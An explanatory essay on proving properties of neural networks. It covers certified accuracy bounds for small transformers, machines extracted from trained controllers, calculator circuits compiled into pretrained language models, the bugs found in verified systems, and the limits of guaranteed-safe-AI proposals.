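The denominator is positive, so only the sign of the numerator matters, and the numerator has one term per position. With the largest and last numbers fixed, the other two, $a$ and $b$, contribute $g(a) + g(b)$ if position is ignored. This sum is at most the larger of $2g(a)$ and $2g(b)$, so if the network is right when both numbers are $a$ and when both are $b$, it is also right when one is $a$ and the other is $b$. The program accounts for the small effect of position by assuming the least favourable order.

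It is therefore enough to check lists made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. There are 87,360 combinations of those three, and the third can appear a few different numbers of times in each. The computation required grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, but only with the square of the list length.

Subcubic programs check pairs of numbers instead of all combinations of three, and use the worst case for whatever is missing. For instance, they treat all numbers well below the largest alike, and calculate as if the head copied whichever of them would do the most harm. This loses little accuracy because those numbers get so little attention. The programs also replace the direct connection's contribution with its worst value over all possible last numbers, which matters more in close cases such as 49 against 50.

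In this table, $v$ is the vocabulary size, $K$ the length of the list and $d$ the length of the vectors. The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations for $K = 4$ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{K+1}Kd$ | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $v^3K^2$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Subcubic | $v^2K^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without separating out averages | $v^2K^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
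| Subcubic, with a simplified direct connection | $v^2K^2 + vd + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | $v^2K^2 + vd + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the computation by a further factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

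### How understanding shortens a proof

The row about averages shows how understanding a network can improve a proof about it. Suppose a quantity $y$ is either 0 or 10. One part of the network contributes $y$, and another contributes $-y$, give or take 1, so the sum is never below −1. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 and −11, so the proof guarantees only that the sum is at least −11. If the average of the second part, $-y$, is first moved to the first part, the worst cases become 0 and −1, and the bound is exact. This requires knowing which parts of the network vary with which quantities. In these networks, it doubled the certified accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

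Gross and colleagues also count the numbers that each proof must look up because the explanation does not supply them. The brute-force proof treats the network as a table of $2^{30}$ unrelated logits, 64 for each input. The cubic proof splits the network into its attention scores, its copying and its direct connection, which leaves about $2^{14}$ numbers. The subcubic proofs leave between $2^{12}$ and $2^{13}$.

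The explanation also has to be faithful. Several subcubic proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern in which the score depends only on a number's size. The closer a network's real table was to that pattern, the higher the bound tended to be, even among proofs of the same length. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers can therefore use such proofs to grade an explanation of a network for accuracy and simplicity.

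### A proved bound on accuracy

The result is neither a correctness theorem nor a test score. It has the form

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\big[f_w(x) \in S(x)\big] \ge b$$

where $P$ gives every list the same probability. A bound of 95.31% permits up to 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million lists, while a network with average accuracy makes about 13,000.

A random test would give a much tighter bound here. Such a network would make about eight mistakes on 10,000 random lists, which supports an error rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence. But the proof's bound cannot result from a lucky sample, and the program counts a list as right only if it has proved that the network answers it correctly, so the user has a correctness theorem for those lists. The remaining lists are undecided, and a high $b$ is of little use if they are the ones that matter in an application.

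### Small terms that nobody can explain

A network's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. In the networks that pick the largest number, the product is very close to a single simple pattern. Each matrix is also fairly close to a simple pattern, with a small remainder that looks like noise. Simplifying the matrices one by one before multiplying them would take less computation, but the error bound would then have to allow for the remainders combining in the worst possible way. That makes the bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the certified accuracy worthless. Gross and colleagues could avoid this only by multiplying out the full matrices.

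Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, met the same difficulty in a feed-forward layer. Their transformers add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Attention is fixed, so the 512 ReLU units do the interesting work. The researchers found that these units approximate an integral. For an input $a, b$ and a possible answer $c$, it is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

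which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. Each unit acts as one rectangle under the curve, and $k$ is one of a few frequencies that the network uses.

By trying every input, Yip and colleagues measured a relative error of 3% to 5% in this approximation. Their proof, which takes time proportional to the number of weights, guarantees only that the error is below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. It assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that the errors of neighbouring rectangles never cancel. In reality they partly do, but the researchers know no efficient way to calculate by how much. The bound also concerns a single step of the network's computation, and it doesn't say how many sums come out right. (All of them do, as a check of every pair shows.)

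### When the explanation is wrong

A mistaken explanation does not make such a proof false, as long as the program checks the explanation against the weights. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, make this a formal requirement. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer, which are not transformers, to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

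Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised network and computes the margin by which that network's logit for the right answer exceeds the others. It then bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must give the right answer. Because the idealised network has a symmetry, a single run establishes its margin for all 14,400 inputs.

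The program took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.2 seconds for brute force, and certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. For about half, it certified 0%, although brute force showed that those networks were accurate too. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of the networks did not have the structure that the explanation describes. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% in every case. Wu and colleagues caution that a bad bound is weak evidence against an explanation, because the fault may lie in how someone turned it into a proof.

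### Extract a machine, then prove it correct

Papazov and colleagues get a full correctness theorem by proving it about a simpler object, which they extract from the trained network. Their networks are controllers that work on an unlimited grid of symbols, much as a person does sums on squared paper. At each step the controller reads the symbol $x_t$ in one cell, writes a symbol there, moves to a neighbouring cell or stops, and updates its hidden state, a short vector $h$:

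$$h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$$

Each symbol has its own matrix $A[x_t]$. Two other sets of matrices turn the old hidden state into scores for what to write and where to move, and the controller picks the highest-scoring write and move. These controllers carry a state from step to step and are not transformers. Papazov and colleagues chose them partly because standard transformers have trouble with such tasks.

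The training examples are traces of an expert program at work. They show what it read, wrote and did at each step, but not its internal state. The controllers generalised far beyond the examples:

| Task | Training traces | Longest training input | Longest test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
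| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Running any encoded Turing machine | 75 | 5 symbols | 500 symbols |

Several runs on each arithmetic task reached the longest test, though others with different training schedules did not. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers of all nines takes 50,070,010 steps, and successful controllers got every step right. The controller for Turing machines, which has 4,335 weights, also ran five machines that were not in its training data.

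Even such long tests do not prove correctness on inputs of every length. Papazov and colleagues built a faulty adder that agrees with the expert on every input of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs only 14 internal states, three more than the expert, so the larger controllers are big enough to represent it, and the training data does not rule it out. They also prove that no algorithm can take any two such machines and compute an input length such that agreement up to that length guarantees agreement on all inputs. Such an algorithm could decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible.

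They extract a discrete machine in one of two ways. The first runs the controller on random inputs, groups hidden states that are close together, and treats each group as one state of the machine. If the result is inconsistent, the procedure halves the distance that counts as close and starts again. The second works for a variant whose matrices contain probabilities. Further training pushes each set of probabilities towards certainty about one outcome, and the procedure then keeps only the most likely outcome in each set.

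Eight proofs show that the extracted machines do exactly what the expert programs do. Five cover machines from the grouping method, one for each task in the table, and three cover the probability variant on binary addition, binary multiplication and Turing machines. Each proof matches the states of the extracted machine with phases of the expert's algorithm and shows that every permitted step preserves the match. By induction, the machine and the program agree on inputs of any length. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them. A program also checks the finite list of transitions.

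### What carries over to the neural controller

The theorems are about the extracted machines. To draw the same conclusions about the trained controllers, Papazov and colleagues need an assumption, which they support with experiments.

The grouping method relies on the assumption that no further run of the controller would change the extracted machine. In one experiment the machine stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, but testing finitely many runs cannot prove that none of the infinitely many others would change it.

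For the probability variant, the assumption is that the hidden state always stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the intended state, however long the run. Suppose the right action leads its closest rival by at least $\mu$ when the hidden state is exact, and rounding changes each score by at most $\rho$. The controller then always takes the right action if

$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho$$

This is the same kind of margin argument used in proofs about constructed transformers, but here no step restores the hidden state to an exact value. After some of the extra training, the second most likely outcomes still had probabilities of about $10^{-7}$. If that much of the probability left the intended state at every step and never returned, less than 1% would remain there after 50 million steps. Longer training reduced these probabilities to the smallest positive numbers that the format can store,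 which makes the assumption far more plausible but does not prove it. A user who wants the theorem without this assumption can run the extracted machine instead of the neural network.

### Turning a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a similar route for transformers. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states and one matrix $M$ for each token. It assigns a value to a string by multiplying the matrices in order, between a starting vector $\nu$ and a final vector $\tau$:

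$$f(w_1 \dots w_n) = \nu^\top M_{w_1} \cdots M_{w_n}\, \tau$$

For decades, computer scientists have had algorithms that compare such automata and verify their properties. If an automaton could replace a transformer, those algorithms would apply to it.

The reduction covers one attention layer and has two steps. The first, which is meant to be exact, rewrites attention as a running average that takes in one token at a time. The published formulas divide by the total attention twice, but dropping the second division easily fixes this. The query is harder to handle because it comes from the last token, which a machine reading from left to right does not reach until the end. Since the model has no position codes, each vocabulary token has only one possible query, so the machine could keep a separate running average for each.

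The second step is approximate. It fills in a table with a row for every beginning $p$ of a string and a column for every ending $s$, each up to a length $\theta$. Each entry is the network's output on $p$ followed by $s$. If the table has rank $r$, meaning that $r$ patterns are enough to build all its rows, an automaton with $r$ states reproduces the network exactly on strings of up to $\theta$ tokens. Otherwise the method keeps the $r$ most important patterns, and the error on each string is at most a constant times the size of what it discards. For longer strings, the guarantee relies only on the assumption that they are rare.

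A property of the automaton therefore holds for the transformer only up to this error. If the automaton never produces a forbidden string, and the two distributions over strings differ by at most 0.01 in total, the transformer produces a forbidden string with probability at most 1%. This bound can be useful, but it is weaker than the exact agreement that Papazov and colleagues prove for their extracted machines.

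The size of the table is the greater obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $\theta = 2$, there are about 2.5 billion beginnings and as many endings, so the table has about $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge they have not been able to run the method on real transformers.

They also offer a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow a given automaton's distribution. As stated, the test accepts with high probability if the distance between the two distributions is below $\varepsilon$ and rejects with high probability if it is above. No fixed number of samples can guarantee this, because a distribution just inside the limit can be almost identical to one just outside. A workable test needs a gap between the distance below which it must accept and the distance above which it must reject, and even then it would give a confidence level rather than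 a proof.

### How large a network these methods reach

| Work | Network | What has been proved |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Transformer with 8,320 weights | Accuracy over all inputs |
| Wu and colleagues | One hidden layer | Accuracy over all inputs, for about half the networks |
| Papazov and colleagues | Controllers, including one with 4,335 weights | Exact correctness of the extracted machines |
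| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | Language model with 33 million weights | A meaningful error bound within single feed-forward layers, but none for the whole model |
| Ladner and Althoff | GPT-2 and other small language models | How closely a readable stand-in matches one layer, near given inputs |

The last two rows concern real language models, but the properties are much narrower. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. A *crosscoder* is a second network, trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared set of features. In principle, a general recipe turns any crosscoder into a proof about its model. The recipe follows the error from layer to layer:

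$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \text{new error in layer } \ell$$

Here $K_\ell$ is the largest factor by which layer $\ell$ can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers would be about 41. The actual errors might be tiny, but the proof could not rule out an error that large. For the whole language model, the bound from the crosscoder is too large to guarantee anything about performance.

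Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use existing verifiers on single layers. Interpretability researchers often replace part of a language model with a simpler network whose features have readable labels, then read the labels. Ladner and Althoff prove upper bounds on how far the replacement's output can be from the original's for all internal states in a small region. In GPT-2, the gap grows in later layers. Direct searches also found larger differences there, so the growth isn't just a weakness of the verifier. The regions come from sampled paraphrases of a sentence because the researchers could not yet carry the full set through the earlier layers, so the proof doesn't cover every paraphrase.

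There are two reasons to expect progress. First, networks can be trained to be easier to verify. Ladner and Althoff retrained one replacement network with the verifier's bound as part of the objective, and the proved gap fell by about 90%. In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a similar penalty doubled the share of a unit's input that comes from its most important feature, from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder described the model. Second, proofs about separate layers could be joined. If the proved range of each layer's outputs fits inside the range of inputs that the next proof covers, the proofs together cover the whole model. For the GPT-2 layer that Ladner and Althoff examined most closely, the input ranges covered are still about five times too small.

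The tools are also improving. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds parts of vision models that provably agree with the full model across a continuous region of inputs. *TorchLean* (2026) defines networks inside the proof assistant Lean, which can then check certificates from other programs against that definition. A language model wrote the eight proofs for Papazov and colleagues, so the work of writing proofs may soon matter less than whether short proofs exist.

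Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. Without one, a proof must either assume that they do or carry out much of the computation in full. Existing explanations are also incomplete. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) know of no established way to obtain provably correct descriptions of the mechanisms inside real-world transformers. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain half of their networks, even though these have a single hidden layer and a task with a complete mathematical description.

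Some properties that people would like to prove are false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed 21% of the time. No method can therefore prove that replacing a word with a synonym never changes GPT-2's prediction. Someone would first have to train a model for which that is true.

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of how errors typically combine. That might scale much better, because typical errors largely cancel. But the result would be an estimate of the network's accuracy, which could be too high.

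## A proved component inside a larger system

An adder is usually part of a larger system, such as an assistant that reads a bill, adds the right numbers and reports the total. A theorem about the adder covers only the addition. The assistant can still misread the bill, choose the wrong numbers or misreport the total, even though the theorem is true.

### Calculators inside two pretrained models

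In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Tanmay Sah builds calculator circuits into two pretrained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 with 3 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion. The circuits add, subtract and multiply positive or negative whole numbers of up to six digits, though two numbers being multiplied can have at most seven digits in total. A compiler calculates the circuits' weights from formulas, without training.

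Both hosts represent each token as a vector of 2,560 numbers. Sah lengthens the vectors by 1,140 numbers in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, and places the circuit in the new dimensions. The weights that would connect the old dimensions with the new ones are zero. When the circuit recognises an expression that ends in an equals sign, it raises the logit of the correct next token until the answer is complete. Making room for the circuit within the original 2,560 dimensions raised Granite's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, from 14.3 to at least 1,743.

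The two parts still share the host's normalisation, which divides each vector by its root mean square:

$$\frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

Here $D$ is the length of the vector. If the 1,140 new numbers are close to zero, they lower the root mean square, and Granite's own numbers come out 20% too large. Sah corrects this by multiplying the host's normalisation weights by $\sqrt{2560/3700} \approx 0.83$. Without the correction, Granite's score on a set of science questions fell from 76.7% to 57.5%, and Qwen's from 92.7% to 38.5%. The circuit's numbers are not always zero, so a small disturbance remains. A theorem shows that if the squared length of the circuit's part is 1% of the host's, the host's numbers change by about 0.5% at most.

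Normalisation also multiplies the circuit's numbers by a factor $\lambda$ that depends on what the host is doing and can vary more than 250-fold. A stored 7 could become 0.07 at one token and 17 at another, so comparing it with a fixed threshold would be useless. The circuit therefore stores a reference value $r = 1$ alongside each number $x$. Normalisation multiplies both by $\lambda$, so the ratio $x/r$ stays the same.

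The host's layers cannot divide, but they can approximate division. Each feed-forward unit multiplies two numbers after passing one of them through $\text{SiLU}(s) = s/(1+e^{-s})$, and for any positive $\lambda$

$$\frac{12}{\pi^2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \text{SiLU}(-e^u \lambda r)\,(-e^u \lambda x)\,du = \frac{x}{r}$$

Changing $\lambda$ only shifts the curve along the $u$-axis, so the area under it stays the same. The circuit replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced values of $u$, one per unit. When Sah used a single scale instead of this sum, the models got only 8.3% and 20.0% of the test problems right.

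### The proved bound and the measured accuracy

The theorem applies, for example, to carries in multiplication. The circuit compares a column total, which should be a whole number, with thresholds at 9.5, 19.5 and so on. A whole number is at least 0.5 away from every threshold, so the carry is right if the error in the total is below 0.5. For totals up to 81, Sah proves that the error stays below 0.15 in float32. In bfloat16, the proved bound is 1.43 at a total of 81 and is below 0.5 only for totals up to 28. The proof therefore guarantees all these carries in float32, but in bfloat16, the format used in most of the tests, carries for totals above 28 need evidence from testing.

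The theorems cover building blocks such as this comparison. None of them states that the assembled calculator answers every valid expression correctly. Sah also says that the accompanying scripts, which check constants and individual cases, are no substitute for a machine-checked proof or for reading the proofs line by line. The evidence about the whole calculator comes from 1,200 test problems:

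| Measure | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit's own output correct, bfloat16 | 99.17% | 100% |
| Circuit's own output correct, float32 | 100% | 100% |
| Finished answer begins with the right number | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| Same, and the host adds no decimals | 90.75% | 99.50% |
| Original model, answer begins with the right number | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| Original model after fine-tuning on arithmetic | 42.2% | 61.7% |

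Sah puts the circuit's weights in a separate side module so that the circuit can run in float32 while the host model stays in bfloat16. This removed the remaining rounding errors in Granite's circuit, but only about 97% of the finished answers began with the right number.

The fine-tuned baseline used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. It trained for only 400 steps on 12,800 examples, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well fine-tuning could do at its best. An ordinary program that recognised the expression and passed it to Python got every problem right, so putting the calculator in the weights needs a justification other than accuracy. Sah suggests doing so in settings where a model is not allowed to run external code.

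The circuits had little effect on the hosts' accuracy at other tasks. Across 4,392 questions on reasoning and knowledge, Granite's accuracy went from 56.47% to 56.92% and Qwen's from 66.14% to 66.37%. But the circuits did change the text the models wrote. When Sah had the modified models continue 80 prompts for 48 tokens with greedy decoding, Granite's text matched the original model's in 40 cases and Qwen's in 62.

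Sah also ran the models on 11,134 prompts where the circuits should do nothing, including news, computer code, dates, decimals and chains of several operations. The circuits never activated. If these were a random sample of real prompts, the rate of false triggers would be below 0.027% with 95% confidence. But Sah chose the categories, and an earlier version had activated on all 50 prompts in one of them, where only the first number had a dollar sign. The result is good evidence about the kinds of prompt tested, but weaker evidence about others.

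### Links around the circuit

The circuit first has to recognise the request. Granite's version failed on "99939-3=" when the expression came at the start of the input, without the usual start marker. The first token's vector was then unusually large, so normalisation shrank the circuit's values and a digit count fell below its threshold. The theorem assumes that $\lambda$ stays within a stated range, and that range has to come from what is known about the host. Sah fixed this case by widening the range the circuit could handle. In "888+-25=", the tokeniser merges the plus and minus signs into one token, so the circuit does not recognise the expression and the host answers unaided.

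The output also has to suit the host's tokeniser. Granite normally represents 1,245 as two tokens, 1 and 245, but an early version of the circuit wrote it as four single digits. On 60 school mathematics problems, correct answers fell from 41 to 22. In 18 of the 19 lost problems, the circuit's arithmetic was right and the host misused the result. It copied 64 as 6.4, read 80 as 8, and generated "Wait, that's wrong" after a correct 1,250.

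Sah then gave the unmodified Granite model some of the same text with the numbers split into single digits, and it made the same kind of mistake, so the added weights were not the cause. Once the circuit wrote numbers in Granite's usual groups of up to three digits, the model got 42 of the 60 problems right.

The answer also has to end in the right place. In a separate test with single-digit output, Qwen got seven of 1,200 problems wrong. Each time, the circuit wrote the correct number and stopped, but the host added more digits. For 10 + −8, the circuit wrote 2 and the host added a 0. When the sums were part of ordinary sentences, the surrounding words usually prevented this.

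Later changes to the model can break the circuit. People often shrink models by rounding the weights to 8-bit or 4-bit integers. When Sah did this to the circuit's weights, the errors reached 37.4 and 81.0, above the permitted 0.5. Rounding only the host's weights and leaving the circuit in float32 kept Qwen's arithmetic accuracy at 100%.

Fine-tuning is harder to contain. If it updates every weight, it can fill in the zeros that separate the circuit from the host. Freezing the circuit's weights would not be enough, because a fine-tuned host could produce vectors of different lengths and push $\lambda$ outside the range the theorem assumes.

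### A story generator and a processor in the weights

In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) insert a trained network, rather than a calculator, into a host model. The inner network writes children's stories one character at a time. During training, they restrict every hidden neuron to an on-or-off decision based on a whole-number sum. The sum's possible values span at most 511, a range small enough for the decision to be made in bfloat16 without rounding. They then compile the network into 40 extra layers placed before the 24 layers of a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

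Related projects compile general-purpose machinery instead. Qwenputer puts a 32-bit processor into a Qwen model, and QwenPU extends it with a unit for vector arithmetic. qwenGPU adds a processor that works on several pieces of data in parallel, and qwenFS adds a file system. QwenPU can run a small story-writing model as an ordinary program, but it needs about 25,000 host tokens per character, while the network in LM² needs one. The LM² network's predictions are weaker, at 1.145 bits per character against 0.894 for the model that QwenPU runs (lower is better).

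LM² matched a separate whole-number version of its story generator in every check, including runs of 300 text characters. Chawla and Dhiman report that the stories still lose track of their characters within a few sentences.

A program outside the model controls when the generator starts. It prompts the host to classify whether a message requests a story, then compares the host's scores for "yes" and "no". This method was right on 56 of 60 messages. The program started the generator for all 30 story requests, but also for four other messages, including a request for a haiku and a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

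### A perfect adder that receives the right numbers 98% of the time

Suppose an assistant contains an adder with a complete correctness theorem, and passes it the right numbers in 98% of requests. In the other 2%, the assistant misreads a number or answers without using the adder. If it still gets a share $a$ of those right, its accuracy is

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02\,a$$

This accuracy is between 98% and 100%. If the assistant also miscopies 1% of the adder's correct results, the first term falls to $0.98 \times 0.99 = 0.970$. Replacing the perfect adder with one that fails once in a million additions would lower accuracy by only about 0.0001 percentage points. At this stage, almost any improvement in reading or copying would raise accuracy more than an improvement in the adder.

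An error becomes more likely as a job includes more sums. If an invoice has 20 sums, failures are independent, copying is perfect and $a = 0$, the assistant gets the whole invoice right with probability $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. If failures cluster, for instance because the assistant misreads only numbers written with a comma, some customers will receive wrong invoices nearly every time and others never will. Even if the failures of the links are not independent, the chance of an error in a single sum is at most the total of the links' failure rates, here 2% + 1% = 3%.

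The theorem still applies in full to every sum for which the adder receives the right numbers. If the software records the adder's inputs, a user who disputes a total can check them, and if they are right, any error must have occurred after the adder. A designer can also remove some of the steps around the adder by using a form with two number fields and displaying the result directly. No language model is then needed to read the request or copy the answer, and the little code that remains may be simple enough to verify as well.

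### Fetzer's argument about proofs and machines

The gap between a proved part and a working product is an old subject in software engineering. In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs as causes of what a machine does. He concluded that proofs could never completely guarantee a program's performance. Fetzer argued mainly against the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written that one could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text.

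In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said the field did not aim to give an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that the same argument would count against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that he opposed only the belief that a proof can guarantee performance. On this view, a proof about an abstract structure can be conclusive, but a claim about a physical machine always depends partly on experience.

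The people who replied most usefully accepted that distinction and asked how much it matters. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports that Bevier, Smith and Young defended verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions. A physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but they thought the difference was too small for Fetzer's objection to matter. Dobson and Randell criticized the supporters of verification for overselling it and Fetzer for failing to see that a proof can serve as evidence that a program will work.

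Barwise himself answers that a proof concerns a mathematical model of the computer, and that its conclusion applies to the real computer to the extent that the model fits. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and models of computers fit better than most. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, later objected to the word "impossible", pointing out that a program can be proved in one step to meet a specification that is always true. The example is trivial, but it shows that the difficulty of a proof depends on how strict the specification is.

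Barwise's answer seems right for the calculator too. The theorem about carries describes a computer that follows the float32 standard, and engineers have good evidence that chips can do so. But a compiler option that speeds up arithmetic can change the values that must be exactly zero to keep Sah's circuit inactive, and then the theorem's model of the machine no longer matches the actual machine.

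McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, lists what can still go wrong after a program is proved correct. The machine can fail, its manual can describe it incorrectly, and the compiler or the program that checks the proof can contain a mistake. The specification can also differ from what the customer wanted. McCarthy thought software would be in much better shape if machine faults were the usual cause of failure.

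### Where the bugs were in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate work across several computers and come with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, and some invalidated the proved guarantees.

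The location of the bugs matters more than their number. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the specifications, in the tools, and in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer (quoted by Faria, 2017, on a system safety mailing list). They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* give examples of the proofs' assumptions, such as how the operating system handles network messages. A specification can also be too weak, for instance if it leaves open whether the system may carry out the same request twice.

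The paper contrasts this with unverified systems, where the researchers' analysis of known bugs found faults in the protocols. Jones (2017), in the same thread, objected that a fair comparison would give the same resources to teams using different methods and see which team produces the most reliable software. The study doesn't settle that question, so it can't show that proofs are the best use of an engineer's time. It does support the narrower conclusion that the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered, and that the faults were concentrated at the boundaries of those parts.

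The calculator shows a similar pattern. Its circuit made no mistakes on the test problems in float32. The wrong answers came from errors in recognising expressions and from what the host did after the circuit stopped. Three software systems and one calculator are a small sample, but they suggest that people who test a product with a proved component should concentrate on the connections between that component and the rest of the system.

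### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from single components to whole AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of methods that combine three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation.

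A good argument for building on verified parts is that a proof can rule out rare faults that tests would miss. Many useful rules, such as a limit on how much money a program may transfer without approval, concern only the program's inputs and outputs. A verified check between the AI system and the bank can enforce that limit however the system arrived at its request, provided that no transfer can bypass the check.

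Many of the properties people care about most, however, concern the world. McCarthy explained the difference with a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification is that the program may clear an aeroplane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. This relates the program's outputs to its inputs, so we can determine mathematically whether the program meets it. Another specification is that the aeroplanes land safely. That also depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots, the condition of the aeroplanes, and the absence of any aeroplane that isn't using the system.

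The same difficulty affects Turkcan's proposal to build exact rules into a perception model. Suppose a car must brake whenever an obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead. A proved circuit could apply this rule without error to every distance it receives. But if the perception model misses a pedestrian, the circuit receives no distance for that pedestrian, and the car drives on even though the circuit has applied the rule correctly.

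McCarthy replied that a mathematical theory of pilots and aeroplanes would make the second specification provable too, relative to that theory. One could then prove that the aeroplanes land safely if the program follows its input-output rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification in question and should, where possible, allow for more than will really happen. If the model lets an aeroplane take anywhere from 30 seconds to five minutes to leave the runway, the proof covers every real aeroplane that leaves within those limits, but not one that bursts a tyre and stays on the runway.

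This reply works well when people can list what might happen and put limits on it. The remaining doubt about the model then limits the whole guarantee:

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{model holds}) + \Pr(\text{model fails})$$

If a verifier proves that the first term is below one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the total bound is still about 1%. Engineers can estimate the second term for a runway from decades of records, but for an AI system that advises millions of people, nobody has a model whose failure rate could be estimated that way.

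*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn the world model themselves, in a form that a verifier can analyse. While working, an agent would refine the model and detect and correct departures from its specification. The paper presents this as a vision and cites earlier work in which researchers learned such models with a measurable error. Learning could keep a model up to date where people cannot write one by hand. But if the estimate of the model's error comes from a sample of the agent's experience, the second term of the bound is again a statistical claim.

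## How to judge a claim of provable correctness

Someone who calls a network provably correct may mean that a theorem covers every number in its weights file, or only that suitable weights exist, or only that the design ought to work. The following seven questions help to find out which they mean. They are in this order because the later ones make little sense without answers to the earlier ones.

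1. Which weights does the claim cover? The best answer is a file that anyone can download, or a program that writes one. Without either, outsiders have nothing to check.
2. Which outputs count as correct, and where does that specification come from?
3. Which inputs does the claim cover? For a constructed computer, the answer includes the permitted instructions, the memory size and the number of steps.
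4. Which arithmetic does the proof assume? The name of a number format may not be enough. In their theorems about low precision, Brösamle and Eckstein round vectors and attention weights after computing them, rather than after every addition along the way.
5. How does the surrounding program choose the output? A proof that assumes the highest logit does not cover sampling.
6. Who checked the proof, and how?
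7. Is the network that runs the same as the one in the proof? Someone may have rounded its weights, fine-tuned it or replaced the attention code with a faster version.

### Five kinds of evidence

For someone who wants to use a particular network, the main kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows, with the strongest first:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive or symbolic certificate of the running network | The stored weights are right on every input of the domain, in the arithmetic that the check covers | Mistakes in the specification or the checking program, and later changes of settings |
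| Machine-checked proof about explicit weights | The theorem follows from the definitions | Whether the definitions match the software |
| Written proof about explicit weights | The same, unless readers have overlooked a mistake | The same, and possible slips in the proof |
| Sampled tests | A bound on the running system's error rate for one distribution | Rare failures and other distributions |
| Existence theorem | Some weights compute the function | Whether any particular network does |

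The ranking depends on the purpose. An existence theorem gives a complete answer to a theorist who asks what transformers can compute, while tests of one network hardly help. The middle rows can also change places, because half a page of algebra about the actual weights may deserve more trust than a machine-checked proof about a simplified model.

Brösamle and Eckstein phrase their Turing machine theorem as an existence claim, but they specify the weights, so it ranks with the written proofs.

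### What a proof checker settles

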